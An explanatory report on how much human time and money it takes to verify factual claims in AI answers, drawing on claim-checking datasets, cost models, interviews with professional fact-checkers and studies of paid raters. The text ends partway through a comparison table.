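# The cost of human verification as a limit on overseeing AI claims

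## What checking an AI claim involves and why it costs human time

Much of what AI language models write consists of claims, which are statements that can be true or false, and some of these claims are false. Verifying a claim means finding evidence for or against it and reaching a verdict. Journalists and reference editors did this work long before chatbots existed, but they had far less text to check, and nobody can look up every claim that a popular AI system makes in a day. Companies, regulators and researchers therefore rely on spot checks, in which people verify a sample of a system's claims. Oversight here means people checking AI output to measure, correct or train the system. How much output they can oversee depends largely on how much time each check takes.

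### One answer, step by step

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected 170 answers from eleven language models to 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, and had three professional annotators check the answers. One question was whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan. One answer began with the claim that there is normally a fee, and later included an instruction to dial 119.

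A checker first splits the answer into atomic claims, each containing one proposition that the checker can judge apart from the rest of the answer. The opening sentence about the fee is already atomic. The advice to dial 119 is an instruction, so it is neither true nor false, but it implies that 119 is the number for an ambulance in Japan, which the checker can look up.

Splitting a text into claims tends to remove context, so the next step is to restore it. If the claim about the fee lacked the words "in Japan", a checker who found an American hospital's billing page might well accept it. In an example from Wang, Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Factcheck-Bench*, nobody can check "It does not have a king" before replacing "it" with "Canada". Missing context is harder to notice when the claim still reads as complete. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and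 Evaluation of Factual Claims*, imagine a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, in which John Smith supports government regulations. If the claim is shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker may find Smith opposing regulation of healthcare and call it false, although the original sentence was true. They propose that missing context matters if adding it would change the verdict. Claims can also need a date. The right answer can change over time for 46% of the Japanese questions, so Niwa and colleagues tie every verdict to a date, which for the ambulance claim is 15 February 2026.

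Checkers then drop any statement that cannot be true or false. If the answer had also called the fee reasonable, they would have dropped that as an opinion. Such statements made up 9% of the 1,913 claims in the Japanese collection. Removing them took human time, because a claim was removed only when all three annotators had read it and agreed.

Next, a program searched for evidence on each claim. It wrote a query, fetched thirty results, and kept up to ten pages from a fixed list of sites such as those of government offices, newspapers and listed companies. The annotators worked through these candidates, which came to 10,011 different pages, and cited 667 of them as evidence. For the ambulance claim, they found a passage stating that users are not currently charged.

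The verdict was therefore "refuted". The other possible verdicts are "supported" and "not enough evidence". Across the collection, annotators labelled 49% of the claims supported and 13% refuted, and could not decide 29%. The undecided claims take a lot of human time. Only two claims in the collection had no candidate page, so for nearly all of the 559 undecided claims, people had pages to read and still reached no answer. Other projects label claims differently. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), for instance, a language model sorts them into supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual. These differences alone make error rates hard to compare across projects, since an undecided claim may count as an error in one and be left out of the calculation in another.

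Wang and colleagues divided the checking of an AI answer into eight steps, ending with correcting false claims and rewriting the answer, and reported that collecting evidence and judging what it showed took the most time and patience. Working by hand, their annotators, who ranged from master's students to professors, needed about an hour and a half for a 120-word answer and more than four hours for a 400-word one. A tool that split the text and fetched web passages cut this to 15 to 30 minutes for answers of 50 to 150 words. But the fetched passages were insufficient for 222 of 661 claims, so someone had to search again by hand.

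### Whole answers, sentences or atomic claims

The work of checking a text depends partly on how finely the checker divides it. The 94 answers that Wang and colleagues annotated contain 311 sentences, which break into 678 claims. With five passages for each claim worth checking, the annotators had 3,305 pairs of claim and evidence to assess. Someone who wanted only a verdict on each answer would record 94 verdicts, but would still have to check everything in an answer before calling it free of error. Judging whole answers saves work mostly by letting the checker stop at the first false statement, in which case nobody learns how much of the rest was sound.

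Sentences are a natural compromise, and researchers used them for some time. The difficulty is that a sentence can be half right. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed statements that their source supported with statements that it did not. They therefore made the atomic fact their unit, and much later work has followed them. They asked three AI systems of the time for biographies of 183 people. A language model cut each sentence into short statements, human annotators revised the cuts, and other annotators compared every statement with Wikipedia. The score of an answer is a simple fraction:

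score = atomic facts that the source supports ÷ all atomic facts in the answer

A system's score is the average over all the answers it gives, leaving out the prompts it declines. ChatGPT scored 58%.

The fraction rests on three assumptions, which *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, restates: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact weighs the same, and the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come fairly close to meeting them. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88 to 96% of the facts, depending on the system. About 70% of the disagreements were open to honest dispute, such as whether an actor who produced one music video "was a producer". The assumption of equal weight looks weaker. Niwa and colleagues had annotators mark how each claim related to the question, and only a quarter of the claims answered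 it directly. A wrong statement about whether the ambulance is free and a wrong aside about the colour of fire engines would lower the fraction equally.

Even a short text can contain many atomic facts. One sentence about the singer Ylona Garcia's television appearances was split into eight, including that a programme called ASAP is a TV show. The biographies averaged between 26 and 41 facts each, depending on the system, and ChatGPT's averaged 4.4 per sentence. There is also no natural place to stop splitting. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" splits into two claims, and that one could continue to "California exists". The human annotators in the FActScore project split the machine's facts further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%.

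How an answer is split into claims affects the result as well as the workload, as *DecMetrics* (2025) notes. An answer with one true and one false statement scores 50%. If the splitter cuts the true statement into three, the score rises to 75%, though the answer is no better. A splitter can also hide an error. If it replaces a wrong birth date with the right one, the checker approves a claim that the answer never made.

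Later methods try to control this. Claimify, by Metropolitansky and Larson, selects the sentences that contain something verifiable, checks them for ambiguity, and then divides what remains into claims. It discards a sentence if readers would be unlikely to agree on what it means. This keeps the checker from judging a misreading, but it also means that vague sentences are never checked. Claimify and three other methods together extracted about 73,000 distinct claims from 396 answers by Microsoft's Copilot, an average of about 46 per answer for each method.

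Splitting an answer into claims now needs little human labour. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers reviewed 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, and 13 could not be understood without the surrounding text. People are still needed mainly to search for evidence and judge the claims.

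### What the check is for

People check AI output for three purposes, and each calls for a different amount of work.

To measure an error rate, people need to check a random sample of claims. Several hundred give a usable estimate whether the system produced ten thousand or ten million, so people can check a smaller share as output grows. The FActScore annotators covered about 500 biographies, enough to rank three systems. An occasional wrong verdict does limited damage to the estimate, provided somebody knows roughly how often the checkers err.

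Catching individual errors before they do harm takes far more work. A random check of 5% of the claims misses, on average, 95% of the false ones, and a verdict doesn't help a reader who has already acted on the claim. One way to reduce the work is to check only the claims that matter most, such as those that answer the question directly. In the Japanese collection, this would cut the work by three quarters but miss 180 of the 250 false claims, because most errors were in the supplementary material. Whether that is tolerable depends on the subject, since a false aside about a drug dose can do more harm than a false main claim about a celebrity.

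Human verdicts also serve as training labels, from which a model learns which claims to make or, if it is itself a checker, which to reject. The number of labels needed depends on the training method and hardly at all on how much the finished system will write. Accuracy matters more than in measurement, because the model may learn a human checker's habitual mistakes. The best training examples are often the hard or suspicious ones, which makes them a poor guide to how often a system errs. Factcheck-Bench, though mainly used to test automatic checkers, has the same limitation. Because Wang and colleagues deliberately picked ChatGPT answers that were likely to be wrong, the share that contained errors (61 of 94) does not measure how often ChatGPT was wrong in ordinary use.

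### The cost formula

The cost of any such exercise is a product of six factors:

cost = answers × claims per answer × share checked × minutes per claim × checkers per claim × wage per minute

Working time is often a more useful measure of the cost of checking than money, because it isn't always possible to hire the right checkers at short notice, even with enough money.

The formula can be applied to the Japanese collection. It had 170 answers with an average of 11.3 claims each, and three annotators judged every claim. Each judgement cost about 2.50 US dollars, which is the time spent multiplied by the wage. The total is a little over 14,000 dollars, or 7.50 dollars per claim. If a service gave a million answers a day, with the same number of claims per answer and the same price per check, verifying every claim would cost about 85 million dollars a day. Verifying one claim in a thousand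 would cost about 85,000 dollars a day.

These factors affect one another. Splitting a text more finely produces more claims, but each takes fewer minutes to check because neighbouring claims often share their evidence. Min and colleagues paid freelancers 15 to 25 dollars an hour and spent about 4 dollars per biography, or roughly 12 cents per fact, about one-sixtieth of the price per claim in the Japanese study. Wages and contracting costs differed, but much of the gap must come from the task. The freelancers compared thirty-odd small facts about one person with a single encyclopedia, mostly with one checker per fact, while the Japanese annotators worked in threes and had a new set of web pages for each claim. A price per claim therefore means little without a description of the claim, the sources and the number of checkers.

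The formula also omits the fixed overhead in human time. Somebody has to write guidelines, test applicants (two hours for each freelancer in the FActScore project) and settle disagreements. This work takes up a large share of the total time in a small exercise and very little in a large one.

### Cheap output and costly checking

AI progress makes it inexpensive to produce more and longer answers, but the cost of checking them still depends on the minutes people spend, the number of checkers and their wage. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), by Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), builds an economic theory on this difference. It covers all the work that AI agents might do, of which factual claims are a small part.

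They give every task two costs. The cost to automate it falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost to verify the result is

c = w × t ÷ S

where w is the expert's wage, t the delay before the truth about the result comes out, and S the expert's stock of experience. Computing power does not appear in this expression. A firm can safely hand a task to AI if automation costs less than the human wage and verification costs less than the firm is willing to spend on it. Where automation is cheap and verification exceeds that budget, firms have a reason to deploy the AI unchecked, and the authors call this region the "Runaway Risk Zone". As computing power grows without limit, the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply approaches one, while the share that people can afford to verify stays where experience and budgets hold it. Exhaustive checking then gives way to triage. In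 their words, "rationing and sampling is inevitable".

Two other mechanisms worsen the problem over time. Experts gain experience by doing routine work, so automating that work leaves fewer people able to check AI claims in the future. Checking also produces labels, corrections and audit logs, which serve as training data and make the next round of automation cheaper.

Nearly all of this comes from a theoretical model. The paper does not estimate the cost of verifying anything, and the gap widens in the model because only one of its two cost functions includes computing power. The measurements it cites are of related things. AI accuracy on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, rose from 4.4% to 71.7% in a single year. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones. In Google's surveys of software teams, greater use of AI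 is associated with less stable releases. These figures are consistent with the theory, but none of them shows that human checking has become slower, more expensive or scarcer.

Two details of the model also limit its use for planning spot checks. The delay t is mainly a period of liability, when an error may go undetected, and it can last years for a business strategy that an expert can read in an hour. For a claim that a web page can settle, the checker's working time matters instead. The effect of expertise is also uncertain. With a fixed wage, more experience makes checking cheaper, but elsewhere in the paper wages rise faster than experience, which makes checking more expensive. If the wage grows with experience to the power of 1.5, a checker with twice the experience works twice as fast but earns 2.8 times as much, so each check costs 41% more. Finding out which case holds requires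 measurement. MIT Sloan's press release, *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), goes further than the paper when it describes checking time as "fixed by biology". In the model, better tools and training both lower the cost of verification, and the tool that Wang and colleagues built saved their annotators a good deal of time.

The main objection is that AI can also do the checking, in which case the cost of verification would fall along with the cost of everything else. Catalini and colleagues accept this and set the cost of a check at that of the human or the machine, whichever is cheaper. But they argue that the saving is partly an illusion, because a checker that resembles the system it tests will share its blind spots. In an interview with Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Catalini described the result as a false sense of confidence.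 The worry is reasonable, but the paper assumes the size of the shared error by setting a penalty far above one. There is also evidence in favor of automated checking. In 2023, the automatic version of FActScore estimated a system's overall score to within 2% of the human result. An accurate average can still hide many wrong verdicts on single claims, which matters little for measuring an error rate but a great deal for catching errors. Estimating how many verdicts are wrong requires people to check a sample of the same claims.

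## How professional fact-checkers work and how long a check takes

Fact-checkers, the journalists whose job is to verify public claims, have the longest experience of how much work a check takes. Most of the published figures for their working time come from interviews, so they are recollections rather than measurements. *True or False* (Micallef, Armacost and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 21 fact-checkers from 19 countries, held in 2020 and 2021. *The challenges of online fact checking* (2020), published by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, draws on interviews with about twenty teams, including Full Fact's own. Both describe a routine that varies little from country to country. People who check AI claims can skip the steps that exist only because the claim was made in public or because the verdict will be published.

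### Choosing the claim

Fact-checkers hear of far more claims than they can check. One in Argentina told Micallef and colleagues that nobody can manage more than 300 reader requests a day. The Spanish site Maldita.es received 1,500 to 2,000 messages a day in the first month of Spain's 2020 lockdown, according to Full Fact. Fact-checkers discard opinions and claims with no usable evidence for or against them. They rank the rest, mainly by how much harm each claim could do if false and how many people it has reached.

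Choosing which claims to check takes a surprising amount of time. For *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (2023), Procter, Arana-Catania and colleagues interviewed eight people at Full Fact and a large British news organisation in late 2021. One news editor applied three tests: how far the claim had spread, how severe its consequences might be, and whether publishing a check would give a fringe idea publicity it lacked. A data scientist at Full Fact had never tried to automate the choice, because a fact-checker had described it as "hours of debate for every check".

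A spot check of AI output selects claims at random instead of through this debate, but checkers still have to discuss what a claim means. For example, one magazine article said that vaccines could not stop the coronavirus from spreading. This was true if the author meant that vaccination does not prevent every infection, but false if she meant that it makes no difference to the spread. The fact-checkers concluded from the rest of the article that she meant the second, which they could then check.

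Fact-checkers choose which claims to check, so their times are not typical of claims in general. Some told Micallef and colleagues that they saw no point in verifying what was "blindingly obvious", but a random sample of AI claims would contain many obvious statements, such as that ASAP is a TV show. Full Fact's interviews show pressure in the other direction, since some teams have monthly targets, for example under their partnership with Facebook, that make straightforward claims attractive.

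### Finding the source and the evidence

A fact-checker in Kazakhstan told Micallef and colleagues how he had checked the claim that a Canadian think tank ranked Hong Kong's police the sixth most reliable in the world in 2019. Most of his questions were about where the claim came from rather than about the police. He first had to find out whether the think tank existed, whether it really was one and not just a firm registered in Canada, and whether it had published such a study. He could then read the study to see how many countries it covered and what criteria it used.

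Almost all the teams Full Fact interviewed regard the source as the key to a check. Africa Check's office in Senegal called identifying it "50% of the work", which is more a figure of speech than a measurement. Finding the source can be laborious when a rumour crosses borders. For example, a Greek fact-checker investigated a video of people burning Bibles, whom social media posts identified as refugees in Greece. His team studied the landscape frame by frame, contacted people in Mexico, and established that the video showed a religious sect there. *Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking* (Juneja and Mitra, 2022), based on interviews with 26 people in 16 organisations, reports that fact-checkers also archive a post before they investigate it, because its author may delete it.

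Checking an AI answer takes little of this detective work, since the answer is itself the original and whoever runs the system can keep a copy. The checker still has to find out whether the information is sound, and fact-checkers are strict about what counts as evidence. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers in 2024, who wanted primary sources such as court documents, official statements and raw data. One avoided citing news articles because "media will provide interpretation". By this standard, the annotators who accepted newspapers as evidence in the Japanese project, or Wikipedia in the FActScore project, had a quicker and less demanding job.

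Many fact-checkers also contact the person who made the claim, who may clear up an ambiguity or provide evidence, but this can be slow. A Brazilian fact-checker told Micallef and colleagues that his team had to call a politician and wait for a response while the false claim kept spreading. With an AI claim there is nobody to call, and asking the system again would only add more claims to check.

Consulting data and specialists is the part of fact-checking that carries over most fully to checking AI claims. How long it takes depends partly on the organisation's rules. Full Fact usually works from documents and turns to a specialist if a claim is broad, technical or on an unfamiliar subject. The news organisation that Procter and colleagues studied consults a specialist by default, and preferably several, to protect its reputation for impartiality. Two organisations could therefore spend very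 different amounts of time on the same claim while following their own rules.

Finding a specialist to consult takes time. When rumours about 5G masts began, fact-checkers at the news organisation spent a lot of time on Google working out whom to ask. Full Fact's staff check a specialist's qualifications, earlier statements and independence before relying on them. They do less of this as their list of contacts grows, so a new team checking AI claims will probably be slow in its first months. Getting official data can also delay a check by anything from hours to months.

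### Writing and review

After finishing the research, the fact-checker in Kazakhstan needs about half an hour to write an article and another half-hour to edit and publish it. Much of the writing effort goes into letting readers repeat the check. A Polish fact-checker told Warren and colleagues that readers should be able to trace every step, down to the page of the database. Fact-checkers also have to fit the verdict to a rating scale or put it in a sentence, and because organisations use different scales, their verdicts on the same claim can differ. Someone checking AI claims to estimate an error rate can record just a verdict, a link and the decisive passage, which takes a few minutes at most.

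Every team in Full Fact's interviews had at least one other editor review the evidence and the argument. Some outlets had up to six layers of editing, and one required at least four editors to approve a draft. The layers do not each verify the claim separately. In the organisations Juneja and Mitra studied, a check usually went through two or three rounds of copy-editing. The first tested whether the evidence supported the verdict, and the later ones dealt with language and made the article more engaging.

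Some reviewers, however, repeat the research. One fact-checker told Procter and colleagues that at Full Fact the reviewer "virtually does the same amount of work as the writer". At least three people there look at every check, and as many as eight or ten may work on a complex one. An American journalist told Warren and colleagues that she had redone the fact-check of one story about seven times, once for each new draft. Repeated research enters the cost formula as the number of checkers per claim. A reviewer who repeats all the research nearly doubles the time spent on verification, while one who reads the finished article for gaps adds much less.

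These interviews can't show how much the extra layers of checking improve accuracy. Fact-checkers have strong reasons to want them, because an outlet that accuses others of spreading falsehoods has a lot to lose by publishing one. A team that only wants to estimate an error rate may do better to spend a reviewer's hours on checking more claims.

### Checking a draft line by line

Magazines and other publishers employ in-house fact-checkers, who verify an article before it appears. Their work, which Juneja and Mitra also describe, resembles checking an AI answer more closely than investigating a rumour does. They receive the draft with the writer's sources and verify every line, which usually contains more than one fact, including the spelling of names. They leave opinions alone but check the context around them, and they try to remove statements too vague to check. One fact-checker, for example,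 had recently argued with a writer over the line that America is more divided today than ever.

Fact-checkers who check another writer's article decide what order to work in, though they don't choose the claims or write a public article themselves. Some begin with the central ideas, because if those are wrong the whole article is in doubt. Others begin with whatever will take longest, such as a claim about a crime that requires documents from a government agency, so they can do other work while they wait. If the writer's source is unreliable, they usually gather three or four others.

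A deep research report, which an AI agent writes with citations after searching many sources, looks much like the draft a writer gives an in-house fact-checker. The main difference is that the fact-checker can send questions back to the writer. One fact-checker who was interviewed sent questions in daily batches to give the writer time to reply. A journalist can say which interview a figure came from and can be held responsible for it. A person checking an AI report has only the text and its citations, and must search for anything else from scratch.

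### Hours, days and months

Published times for a fact-check include other work besides verification, and most come from a single person. They appear below with the years of the interviews.

| Part of the work | Time | Source | Needed for an AI claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the claim | "Hours of debate" per check | Procter and colleagues, 2021 | Only to settle what the claim means |
| Whole check, easiest claims | 1 hour | Micallef and colleagues, one fact-checker in Kyrgyzstan, 2020–21 | Mostly |
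| Whole check, most claims | 2 to 3 days | The same fact-checker | In part, as it includes waiting |
| Whole check, very difficult claims | A month or more | The same fact-checker | In part, as it includes waiting |
| Whole check, other fact-checkers | From "a couple" of claims a day to a few days per claim | Micallef and colleagues, 2020–21 | In part |
| Waiting for an official reply | A few hours to more than a month | Full Fact, 2020 | Only if published evidence does not settle the claim |
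| Writing | 30 minutes | Micallef and colleagues, one fact-checker in Kazakhstan, 2020–21 | No |
| Editing and publishing | 30 minutes | The same fact-checker | No |
| Review | Nearly as long as the writer's own work | Procter and colleagues, one fact-checker at Full Fact, 2021 | If a second person checks the claim |

The figure of two to three days is elapsed time, during which the fact-checker may be working on something else while waiting for a ministry to reply. For planning, a more useful figure is the couple of claims a day that some fact-checkers manage. Two checks in an eight-hour day leave at most four hours for each. If writing, editing and publishing take one of those hours, as they do in Kazakhstan, about three remain for everything else, including the search for new claims. The easiest checks take an hour in total, so the verification itself must take less.

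Professional fact-checkers seem to take between a fraction of an hour and three hours to check a claim when they don't have to wait for anything. If a reviewer repeats the work, the upper end rises to about six hours of work in total. This estimate combines the recollections of different people in different countries, so it would be unwise to budget from it without a trial.

It is also far more time than the Factcheck-Bench annotators needed, who checked a whole 120-word answer by hand in an hour and a half. Part of the gap arises because fact-checkers typically deal with disputed statements that somebody had a motive to distort, and one "claim" may really be several. Fact-checkers who work from Facebook's list of suspicious posts told Micallef and colleagues that these take longer to check because a single post often contains multiple statements. Much of an AI answer, by contrast, consists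 of undisputed facts that one reference page can confirm. Where an answer touches on a political controversy or a circulating rumour, the fact-checkers' hours are the better guide to how long a check will take.

Long waits barely change the number of person-hours a check takes. They have little effect on an estimate of last month's error rate, but they prevent checkers from stopping an error before users act on it.

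### Lateral reading

Fact-checkers save some time by reading less. Wineburg and McGrew (2019), in *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, compared ten professional fact-checkers with ten historians who held doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates. The participants thought aloud as they judged live websites and searched for information on social and political questions. In one task they compared the sites of the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body, and the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that broke away after the Academy supported adoption by same-sex couples. All the fact-checkers judged the Academy's site more reliable. The historians were divided, and most of the students preferred the College's.

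Across the tasks, the fact-checkers reached better-founded conclusions in a fraction of the time. The historians and students mostly stayed on the page and judged it by its logo, domain name, references and tone. A site's owner controls these features, and a small campaigning group can make them look as good as those of a large professional body. The fact-checkers glanced at the page, left it, and opened new browser tabs to see what others said about the organisation behind it. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading. The fact-checkers also looked over a page of search results before clicking on any.

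Lateral reading is fast because a longer page does not take longer to check, and because somebody else has usually investigated the organisation already. Historians' habit of close reading is a disadvantage here, because they study a text carefully before finding out whether it deserves the effort. The experiment included only ten fact-checkers, so it gives only a rough estimate of the size of the difference. Its tasks also included sites with a misleading appearance, where lateral reading helps most, so the advantage would probably be smaller on ordinary pages.

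Lateral reading establishes whether a source is trustworthy, but a trustworthy source can still be wrong, and an AI system can misreport it. One journalist told Warren and colleagues that if an AI tool gave her sources, she would still click through to each one to make sure the tool had reported it accurately. For AI answers, lateral reading is most useful for quickly discarding bad sources before the slower work of comparing the claim with a good source.

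Fact-checkers also save work by using their own archives. One at Full Fact told Procter and colleagues about checking a television programme's claim that 90% of people in hospital with COVID were unvaccinated. The fact-checker had recently written on the subject and could start from the figure they already knew, which was about 36%. Fact-checkers often start with earlier checks on unfamiliar subjects too, because these have been edited and link to the source documents.

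### Live verdicts and the preparation behind them

Reuse also lets fact-checkers deliver verdicts during a live debate. Full Fact's *Multitasking, AI tools and 22,785 words of preparation* (2025) describes its coverage of the first televised debate of Britain's 2024 election, between Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer. The team published more than 20 posts during the hour-long debate.

Full Fact does most of its research before an event. Politicians repeat themselves, so it compiles a shared document of claims it has checked and expects to hear again, with verdicts and sources. During the 2024 campaign, more than a dozen fact-checkers and volunteers kept this document up to date, and by polling day it was 22,785 words long. On the night of an event, one person records the claims with the help of an automatic transcript, and AI tools flag those that resemble earlier ones. Several others look up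 the evidence, and at least two editors choose what to publish and review it.

The team normally has four to ten fact-checkers in addition to the editors. Six to twelve people working for an hour on 20 posts spend 18 to 36 minutes of working time per post, not counting preparation or the staff who handle social media. Even a verdict that appears within minutes therefore takes a fair amount of work. New claims are harder to check. When Liz Truss said in 2022 that she was the first prime minister to have attended a comprehensive school, a fact-checker began contacting her predecessors' old schools. Theresa May had attended one too, and the team had to confirm that the school was already a comprehensive when she was there.

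People who oversee AI systems could build a similar store of verdicts. An assistant that answers the same questions for many users will repeat many of its claims, and each one takes little time to check after the first check. The store saves less time on unusual questions, where nearly every claim is new. Overseers would also have to keep the verdicts up to date, or they would mark some correct answers as false. They would need to compare the wording of new claims with stored ones carefully, since a small change can make a true statement false.

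### Journalists as assessors of AI answers

In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised a study in which professional journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed AI assistants' answers to common questions about the news. DW gives "Can Trump run for a third term?" as an example. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the broadcasters worked in 14 languages and tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. A companion guide by the EBU and BBC reports that the study covered more than 3,000 answers and took place in June and July. Split evenly, that would be about 136 answers for each broadcaster over two months.

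Besides looking for false statements, the journalists judged whether an answer attributed information correctly, separated opinion from fact, avoided editorialising and gave enough context. The EBU (2025) reported that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing. According to ASIS International, 81% of all the answers had some problem, including minor ones.

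These rates are per answer, so they are a poor guide to the share of claims that were false. If each answer contained about 11 claims, as in the Japanese collection, and each answer with a major accuracy problem contained exactly one false claim, then a 20% rate per answer would mean that fewer than 2% of claims were false. The true figure depends on how many claims the answers contained and how the errors clustered.

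The study shows how a large spot check can work across languages. Each broadcaster supplied journalists who already followed the news and knew the local language, so they needed less background research than an outsider would. The drawback of dividing the work is that 22 newsrooms may not share the same idea of a "significant" issue. The results also date quickly. In an earlier BBC study, published in February 2025, 51% of answers had significant issues. ASIS International gives 37% as the comparable figure in the later study. That figure evidently covers only the BBC's part, since the figure for all broadcasters was 45%. The companies behind the four assistants have replaced their models since the summer of 2025, so finding a current error rate would require a fresh sample and more of journalists' time.

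### How much the profession can check

Few organisations do this work, and their number has begun to fall. In *2026 census*, Ryan (2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects on 1 June 2026, in 116 countries and 70 languages, for the Duke Reporters' Lab, which has tracked them since 2014. The total is still more than double that of 2016, but in 2025 only 10 projects started while more than 30 stopped. The Washington Post dropped its Fact Checker column after almost 20 years. Money is the main difficulty. Meta ended its payments to American fact-checkers in early 2025. In an International Fact-Checking Network survey of more than 100 organisations, three-quarters described themselves as financially vulnerable or in crisis, and more than a third had cut staff in the previous year.

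Published output gives a better idea of how many people and hours are available than the census, which counts projects ranging from teams of about five to departments of large news agencies. In the first five months of 2025, fact-checkers around the world published about 38,000 articles with ClaimReview, a tag that lets search engines recognise a fact-check. Ryan put the figure at about 40,500 for the same months of 2024. Some organisations do not use the tag, so the real output is higher.

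Still, 38,000 articles in five months is about 250 a day, and 250 claims would fill only about 22 AI answers of the average length in the Japanese collection. Fact-checkers could check many more AI claims than that if they didn't have to choose the claims, write articles or do most of the editing, and if the claims were easier to check. But even a hundredfold increase would cover only about 2,200 answers a day, and fact-checkers would have no time left to check politicians' claims.

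## How fast and how accurate paid raters are

Organisations that need thousands of verdicts often hire raters to label claims. These raters usually have no special knowledge of the subject. Their speed is easier to establish than that of fact-checkers, because whoever orders the labels pays for the hours, but published figures still range from ten seconds to three minutes per verdict. Much of the difference depends on what counts as a claim and how much of the search someone else has already done.

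### Three minutes per verdict

The Japanese collection provides the most useful figure for AI answers. Niwa and colleagues bought their labels from an annotation company, which assigned three native Japanese speakers. Each rater judged all 1,952 claims that a language model had extracted from the answers, including 39 that the researchers later dropped as duplicates or unintelligible. The 5,856 verdicts took 294 person-hours, or about three minutes per verdict and nine minutes of rater time per claim.

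The researchers paid the company about 50 dollars per hour of checking, though the raters' wages were presumably lower. The price of 7.50 dollars per claim is not unusual. AVeriTeC, a collection of claims from fact-checking articles, cost roughly 9 euros per claim.

In those three minutes, a rater read the question and the answer, then opened the candidate web pages in a fixed order until one settled the claim. The rater labeled whether the claim was true and how much it mattered to the question, and copied the link and the decisive passage. If the claim was false, the rater also marked the smallest part that needed to change. The time does not include splitting the answers or searching the web, which software did. It also excludes a pilot in which three people checked 219 answers, and the discussions that settled the last few disputed labels.

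Several rules kept the work short. The search program discarded PDF files, because documents dozens of pages long would have cost too much to read. Raters could not follow links from a candidate page or use pages that required a login or payment. They also accepted a claim that something had not happened if none of the candidate pages mentioned it. One such claim was that the Japan Meteorological Agency had not announced that extreme heat would begin in April 2024. A fact-checker would probably have asked the agency.

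Times also varied widely around the three-minute average. Each claim had 9.4 candidate pages on average, so a rater who opened all of them in three minutes would have had 19 seconds for each. Raters could stop at the first decisive page, but they had to look through the whole set before leaving a claim undecided. Undecided claims therefore probably took longer than three minutes, and a subject with more of them would cost more to check.

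For an average answer, with 11.3 claims, the sum is simple:

11.3 claims × 3 minutes = 34 minutes for one rater

34 minutes × 3 raters = 1.7 person-hours

The three raters together cost 7.50 dollars per claim, or about 85 dollars for an answer with about 11 claims. One rater could check 14 such answers in eight hours without a break. The answers contained between one and 24 claims, so a single rater would need between three and 72 minutes to check one.

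These times apply to raters who check every claim in an answer and so read it only once. In a spot check that takes one claim from each of many answers, the rater has to read a new answer for every claim. If reading the question and answer takes two minutes, that adds about 11 seconds per claim when the rater checks all 11.3 claims in an average answer, but the full two minutes when the rater checks only one. A planner who samples single claims should therefore allow closer to five minutes per claim than three.

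### From ten seconds to three minutes

Five years earlier, a much larger project, *FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021), had reported nearly the same pace. Its raters gave verdicts on 87,026 claims at an average of 165 seconds each, or about 4,000 hours. They searched for evidence themselves, but only within English Wikipedia, and marked every sentence or table cell that supported the verdict. The searches were short, averaging 1.3 queries and fewer than one click on a link. In 84% of cases, the claim contained words that matched the name of the right page.

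Other paid workers had written these claims from Wikipedia pages, so the evidence nearly always existed, and only 5% of the claims ended up undecided. But the claims were long. One names the screenwriter of the film *Red Sundown*, the author of the story it was based on and three of that author's pen names, which makes five atomic claims. The raters had an easier search than those in the Japanese project but more to verify in each claim, so the similarity between 165 seconds and three minutes is partly a coincidence.

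The fastest figure comes from *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025), in which raters could check roughly 350 claims an hour, or about ten seconds each. Two people fluent in English, French, Spanish and German checked small language models' short answers to factual questions. Each question could be answered from a single Wikipedia page, and the raters received that page's summary box and the three passages most similar to the question. They sometimes had to consult other Wikipedia pages, for instance when a model gave an unexpected answer that might still be right. They labelled each claim "correct" or "incorrect". Anything they could not verify counted as incorrect, so they did not need a long search to justify a separate "unverifiable" label.

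The main reason for the speed, however, is that the "claims" are fragments. A program cuts each answer at punctuation marks and at common words such as "the" and "was". If a model answers that the first Carolingian king was Clovis, the raters mark "Clovis" as wrong and the words introducing the name as correct. Judging those introductory words takes almost no time. Before the researchers removed ambiguous cases, an answer contained 5.3 fragments on average, so 350 fragments an hour is about 66 answers, or 55 seconds per answer. Since each answer responds to one simple question, 55 seconds is a fairer figure to compare with the three minutes for an atomic claim. Much of the remaining gap is probably because the Japanese raters also had to look through several pages for a decisive passage and record where they found it.

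A project that used atomic claims but also supplied the evidence falls in between. For *VISTA*, Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) had three linguistics students label 888 claims from dialogues, each with a reference text. One claim was that modern accounting dates from 1494, and its reference text was a single sentence saying so. The students also corrected the list of claims, which a language model had written. The researchers estimated from trial runs that the work would take each student less than seven hours, or at most about 28 seconds per claim. At 200 dollars per student, three verdicts on a claim cost about 68 cents, one-eleventh of the Japanese price.

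| Project | Time per verdict | What the rater judged | What the rater received | What the rater had to produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dentan and colleagues | About 10 seconds (55 per answer) | Fragment of a short answer | Excerpts from the relevant Wikipedia page | Verdict |
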